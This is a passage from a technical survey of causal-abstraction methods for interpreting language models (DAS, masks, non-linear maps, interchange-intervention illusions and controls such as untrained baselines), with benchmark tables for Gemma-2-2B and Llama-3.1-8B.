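| Variable | Gemma-2-2B, MFA | Gemma-2-2B, DBM | Gemma-2-2B, DAS | Llama-3.1-8B, MFA | Llama-3.1-8B, DBM | Llama-3.1-8B, DAS |
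|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85.7% | 69.7% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Country | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% | 62.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Language | 64.0% | 58.0% | 69.7% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 69.1% |
| Answer position, colours | 80.2% | 82.1% | 92.0% | 70.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

On the city task, MFA beats masks on ordinary coordinates in five of six cases and scores slightly higher than the original DAS on the continent attribute. With Llama-3.1-8B, though, the orthogonal variant from the 2025 competition scored 7 to 16 points higher than MFA on all three attributes. On the answer-position task, MFA scores 12 points below DAS in one model and 21 points below in the other. That task's validation set has only 50 questions, so the two-point difference between MFA and DBM in Gemma-2-2B means little, but the gaps between MFA and DAS are too large to dismiss for that reason.

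Shafran and colleagues also trained a mask over the centres alone, without the directions inside each region. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores on cities hardly changed, at 86% for the continent, 59% for the country and 64% for the language. The score for the answer position fell from 80% to 39%. An activation's region alone seems to be enough to control a city's continent about as well as the full method does, but the position of the right answer depends on smaller differences within a region.

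## Whether a high score shows that the variable is there

DAS swaps along straight directions. The regions that Shafran and colleagues use loosen that restriction, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it at all. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if researchers drop the restriction altogether, they can learn nothing about the network from a perfect score, because some map will fit almost any network to almost any algorithm for its task.

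### Maps that can fit anything

Replace the rotation in DAS with any function $\phi$ that has an inverse. The swap becomes

$$h \leftarrow \phi^{-1}\big(m \odot \phi(h(s)) + (1-m)\odot \phi(h(b))\big)$$

and DAS is the special case $\phi(h) = Rh$. The theorem states that a $\phi$ with perfect IIA exists for any algorithm under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
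2. Two different inputs never give the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network has room to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it rarely fails in practice.

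The banana question shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose $\phi$ writes the answer position into one coordinate and uses the others to identify the whole prompt, which the second assumption makes possible. Swapping in a source with position 2 creates the code "position 2, banana question". No prompt produces that code naturally, so $\phi^{-1}$ can be chosen to send it to any activation vector, including one on which the network outputs B. The map then looks up the second letter, so the network needn't contain a position variable.

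The theorem proves that such a map exists, but doesn't guarantee that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can by using reversible neural networks for $\phi$. On hierarchical equality, their linear maps reproduced the familiar drop in scores in the deeper layers. Their non-linear maps scored almost perfectly at all three layers, so the evidence that the two equality variables sit in the first layer depends on the restriction to linear maps. Even on untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map scored above 80% in the best of five attempts.

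The results are starker for language models, where non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size tested. The models came from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the task was the one about Mary and John, with a single variable for the order in which the names appear. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the first step. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

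That last result is the best empirical argument for linear maps. A simple theoretical argument is that a rotation can only re-describe the activations, so the network must perform any non-linear step in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this view but admit they can't justify it formally. They advise deciding case by case, because some variables may lie along curves. They cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix.

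A circle lies in a plane, so DAS can handle it by swapping the whole plane, which takes two directions. Linear maps fail when two variables share the same directions and only a non-linear function can separate them. How often this happens in language models is an open question.

Using a linear map doesn't completely remove the problem either. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the map had probably learned some of the task. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, offer a way to detect this. They learn a linear subspace much as DAS does, but can take the target answers from the network instead of from a causal model. On school science questions, they looked at 111 pairs in which Gemma-2-2B had answered the source question wrongly. A subspace that captures what the network computed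 should transfer its mistakes too. The subspace trained on the correct answers transferred the network's wrong answer in 72.1% of these pairs, compared with 79.3% for one trained on the network's own top answers and 85.9% for one trained on its full probabilities. Most studies filter out such pairs before testing, so their scores can't show whether a map has learned part of the task.

Stricter test data also helps. The non-linear maps for the names task did well on new sentences, but those sentences reused names from training. When training and testing used different names, IIA was low. The maps had apparently learned how to handle particular names. This is the kind of outside contribution that Sun and colleagues feared from their hypernetwork.

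### Swaps through a dormant direction

A linear swap can also get the right output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), and a network with three neurons is enough to illustrate it:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $x$, and the network computes it through $h_3$. The first neuron also holds $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second neuron is dormant, with a strong connection to the output but a value of zero on every input. With $x = 1$ in the base and $x = 3$ in the source, a correct swap should change the output from 1 to 3.

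| What the swap copies | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| $h_1$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| All of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_3$ | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

Copying the first neuron, the second, or both does not change the output. But a swap along the diagonal between them changes $h_2$ by half the difference in $h_1$, and the output weight doubles that change. This gives the right output for every base and source, so the diagonal has an IIA of 100% even though the network never uses either neuron to compute its answer. Infinitely many other directions also have an IIA of 100%, and the DAS loss does not distinguish between them.

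Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Wu et al. argue that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

The earlier two-neuron network for "p and q" supports part of this defence. Its output depends only on the sum of the two neurons, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect on it. The correct direction for p, at 20 degrees, has a component of this kind. If a researcher removed that component as suspicious, the remaining direction would be at 45 degrees, which does no better than making no swap. A component that has no effect on the output can therefore be essential for telling p from q.

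On ordinary inputs, activations in the two-neuron network vary in every direction, while $h_2$ in the three-neuron network is always zero until the swap changes it. A researcher could catch the illusion in this example by comparing the swapped activations with natural ones, or by swapping the whole plane that contains the suspicious direction and checking whether the effect disappears.

### Activations the network never produces

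Copying coordinates from one activation into another often creates unnatural activations, and dormant directions are an extreme case of this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that it will eventually happen for any shape of activation space except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

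In the two-neuron network, the four natural activations are the corners of a tilted square. Swapping along the tilted direction for p moves one corner onto another, but copying the first neuron can produce (0.6, 0.94), which matches no input. So a good choice of directions can keep the swapped activations natural, provided that ordinary inputs also produce every combination of the variables' values.

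The same paper measured divergence in real networks for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and Boundless DAS. It used the earth mover's distance, an optimal transport measure of how far one cloud of points must move to match another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. The paper also notes that some experiments multiply features by up to 15. PLOT uses even higher strength factors, though it divides the strength among the sites in a handle.

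Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if the later layers ignore it. When the next weight matrix $W$ sends the change $v$ to zero,

$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the rest of the network proceeds as if nothing had happened. It is also harmless if the later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate and the swap pushes the coordinate further in the same direction. Whether these changes matter depends on the claim, though. A change with no effect on the output can still affect an intermediate layer, which would mislead a researcher studying that layer.

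Divergence does mislead when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave unused, as with $h_2$, because the model then gives the predicted answer, which seems to confirm the hypothesis. Divergence can also change behaviour that the test doesn't measure. For example, IIA on the banana question measures only the next token, so a swap could produce the right letter and still disrupt everything the model writes afterwards.

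The proposed remedy adds a "counterfactual latent" loss to DAS training, which penalises swapped activations for diverging from natural ones. In a test with Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, this loss reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. A second version, which penalises divergence only along the directions assigned to causal variables, improved swaps on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. The paper presents the method as a first step.

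A penalty of this kind would work well in the three-neuron network. Intervening along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_3$ gives (3, 0, 3), the same activations that the network has when $x$ is 3, so the penalty would be zero. But distance is a poor way to choose between two directions that both produce unnatural activations. Copying $h_3$, the neuron that the network uses, gives a vector 1.41 from the nearest natural one, while the misleading diagonal gives a vector only 1.22 away.

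### A score that holds only on some inputs

Even a natural swap can work for a reason that applies to only part of the data. Li and colleagues developed their bucketing method to find out which part. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate site with DAS or another search.
3. Link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link.
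4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

The third step resembles the graph that Geiger and colleagues built in 2021, but it tolerates a few failed swaps. The fourth step checks that the grouping holds on inputs that were not used to create it, because selecting inputs after seeing which swaps worked can make a bad site look good.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the method on the GPT-2-small model that evaluates "(A and B) or C", using the weaker site for the final value. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "A and B" was true. Swaps usually worked within each group and failed between them. Two classifiers could predict the group of an unseen input, one from the truth values of A, B and C and the other from SAE features from the site.

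Arithmetic supports their explanation that the site holds only C. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, swapping C gives the wrong answer only when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. That happens for 3 in 16 pairs, so the expected IIA is 81%, close to the observed 78%. Without the groups, a researcher could easily take this score as evidence of a noisy but genuine site for the final value.

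The high scores within groups also need careful interpretation. When "A and B" is true, the final value is always true, so every pair in that group is invariant and even a handle that does nothing would score 100% there. The contrast between the groups is therefore more informative than the score within either one.

The grouping can also suggest a better causal model. Li and colleagues began with a model that contained only the final value, then added "A and B" because it separated the two groups. DAS found a nearly perfect site for the new variable at token 81, layer 7, and a weaker one at token 78, layer 5. They then grouped the inputs by the results of swaps at the weaker site and identified A as the next missing variable. Adding it completed the formula. This is encouraging, but the task has only three underlying truth values, which the researchers already knew. It will be harder to recognise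 what separates two groups of ordinary sentences.

Testing a handle on inputs in several formats can also reveal limits that a test on one format would miss. Muratore and Mathis trained handles for the answer position at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, then tested them on questions with different labels. When both the base and the source used lowercase letters, every handle scored 100%. When only the source used digits, the model's answer to the base question followed the source's position in 92% to 96% of pairs. When the base used digits, this fell to between 45% and 49%, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly on its own. They conclude that the subspace stores position independently of the source's labels, but that the model doesn't rely on the subspace alone when the options have digits.

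### Three readings of the missing carry

The carry in 17 + 25 began as the obvious example of a causal variable, and no search has located it convincingly. Muratore and Mathis compared Mueller and colleagues' results with their own method, PSI, and with random subspaces of the same size at the same sites. The scores below are IIA at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
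|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 26% (26%) | 26% (26%) |
| Whole vector | 35% (29%) | 45% (35%) |
| DAS | 35% (31%) | 65% (54%) |
| DBM, ordinary coordinates | 43% (33%) | 58% (47%) |
| DBM, principal components | 44% (32%) | 56% (37%) |
| DBM, SAE features | 44% (32%) | 55% (38%) |
| PSI | 46% (38%) | 64% (52%) |

Published versions of the benchmark disagree about these scores. Muratore and Mathis used the latest version, which they could reproduce from the released code.

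The floor is 26% because of how Mueller and colleagues chose the pairs. In half of them, the source is a random sum, and the carry changes about half the time. In the rest, the carry always changes. An intervention that does nothing is therefore right about a quarter of the time. A whole-vector swap can't isolate the carry from the digits, so its scores of 35% and 45% are a more demanding baseline than the floor. DAS does no better than the whole-vector swap in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B it scores 20 points higher, which Mueller and colleagues describe as only "faint signs of success".

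These models may not use a carry. Gemma-2-2B answered only 65% of the benchmark's additions correctly, compared with 96% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it may not have learned a reliable procedure. A model that adds by another method, perhaps using the helix that Sutter and colleagues mention, might not need a separate carry variable.

The carry may also exist in a form that a linear swap can't isolate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it could have an "onion" representation, in which several values use the same directions at different scales. PSI gives this idea some indirect support. It trains its subspace on different targets from DAS but reached almost the same score in Llama-3.1-8B, so a better linear training procedure may not be enough. A non-linear map is the natural next step, but given Sutter and colleagues' results, even a score of 100% would be weak evidence unless the same kind of map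 failed on an untrained model.

The search may also have missed the right site. Mueller and colleagues tried only the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. A carry could exist briefly at some token in between and reach the last token only after the model has added it to the tens digit. Mueller and colleagues think the two models' scores probably differ because Llama-3.1-8B treats a two-digit number as a single token, while Gemma-2-2B reads and writes each digit separately.

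Neither this evidence nor Dalton's experiments on longer sums show which reading is correct. Probes predicted the carry with similar accuracy at every layer they covered, but changing the activations along the probes' directions didn't control the carry. Boundless DAS used 1,024 pairs for training and 256 for tuning. On 64 new pairs, its interventions produced the complete predicted answer once in a checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and eight times in the final model after reinforcement learning.

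The whole-vector swaps transferred even less well. Dalton chose between them using only 16 development pairs, and the chosen swap never gave the predicted answer on 64 separate pairs. Its true success rate on such pairs is therefore probably below 5%. Sixteen pairs are too few to choose reliably, because a swap that works only 5% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, which could be enough to rank it above the others.

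Another of Dalton's experiments suggests why these swaps might fail even at a sensible site. The model writes out its working as it adds. Hiding the step that uses a carry, by preventing the model from attending to it, disrupted the answer little more than hiding a random step did. Hiding both that step and the one before it disrupted the final model's answers more than hiding a random pair of steps did. The model can apparently recover a carry from its own text, so it might also use that text to undo a swap.

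### Lucky winners and how to catch them

All three readings encourage researchers to search more widely, with more tokens, more layers or more flexible maps. But each new candidate is another opportunity for a useless handle to score well by luck. Suppose every candidate has a true IIA of 50%, and their errors are independent. The best score a researcher should expect is:

| Candidates tried | Tested on 50 pairs | Tested on 200 pairs |
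|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 26, one for each layer of Gemma-2-2B | 64% | 57% |
| 260, with ten sizes at each layer | 70% | 60% |

Neighbouring layers usually have similar errors, so the real inflation should be smaller. It still increases with the size of the search and is largest for small test sets.

Held-out pairs correct this error. If the researcher picks the best candidate on one set of pairs and scores it on another, a useless handle has an expected score of 50%, however many candidates there were. But new pairs of the same kind can't reveal that a map has learned the task, as the experiment with reused names shows. The held-out set should also contain names, numbers or formats that weren't used to train the map.

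Random subspaces show how much of a score comes from the choice of pairs. Muratore and Mathis tested three models on colour and science questions. For the answer position, random subspaces scored 33% in every case, the same as a swap with no effect. For the answer letter on colour questions in Gemma-2-2B, random subspaces averaged 19%. Random subspaces can also test whether a high score comes from an extra trained component rather than from the subspace. Muratore and Mathis trained a small controller that sets the answer position directly, without a source input. It succeeded on 94.8% of requests when they trained it together with its subspace, 81.7% inside a DAS subspace, and 34.2% inside a random one. The controller therefore depended heavily on having the right directions.

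A random subspace isn't trained, however, so it doesn't show how much a trained map can achieve by itself. To measure that, the researcher needs to repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same kind of map, number of pairs and choice of sites. The researcher also has to drop the usual filter that keeps only inputs the network answers correctly, because an untrained network rarely answers correctly. If the map scores as well on the copy as on the trained network, its score is not evidence about what the network learned.

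This control doubles the computing time, which is a good practical reason to use the faster searches. In the time full DAS needs for one search on the multiple-choice task, a researcher could run PLOT-DAS on the trained network and 19 untrained copies, and learn how high the score goes when the variable is absent.
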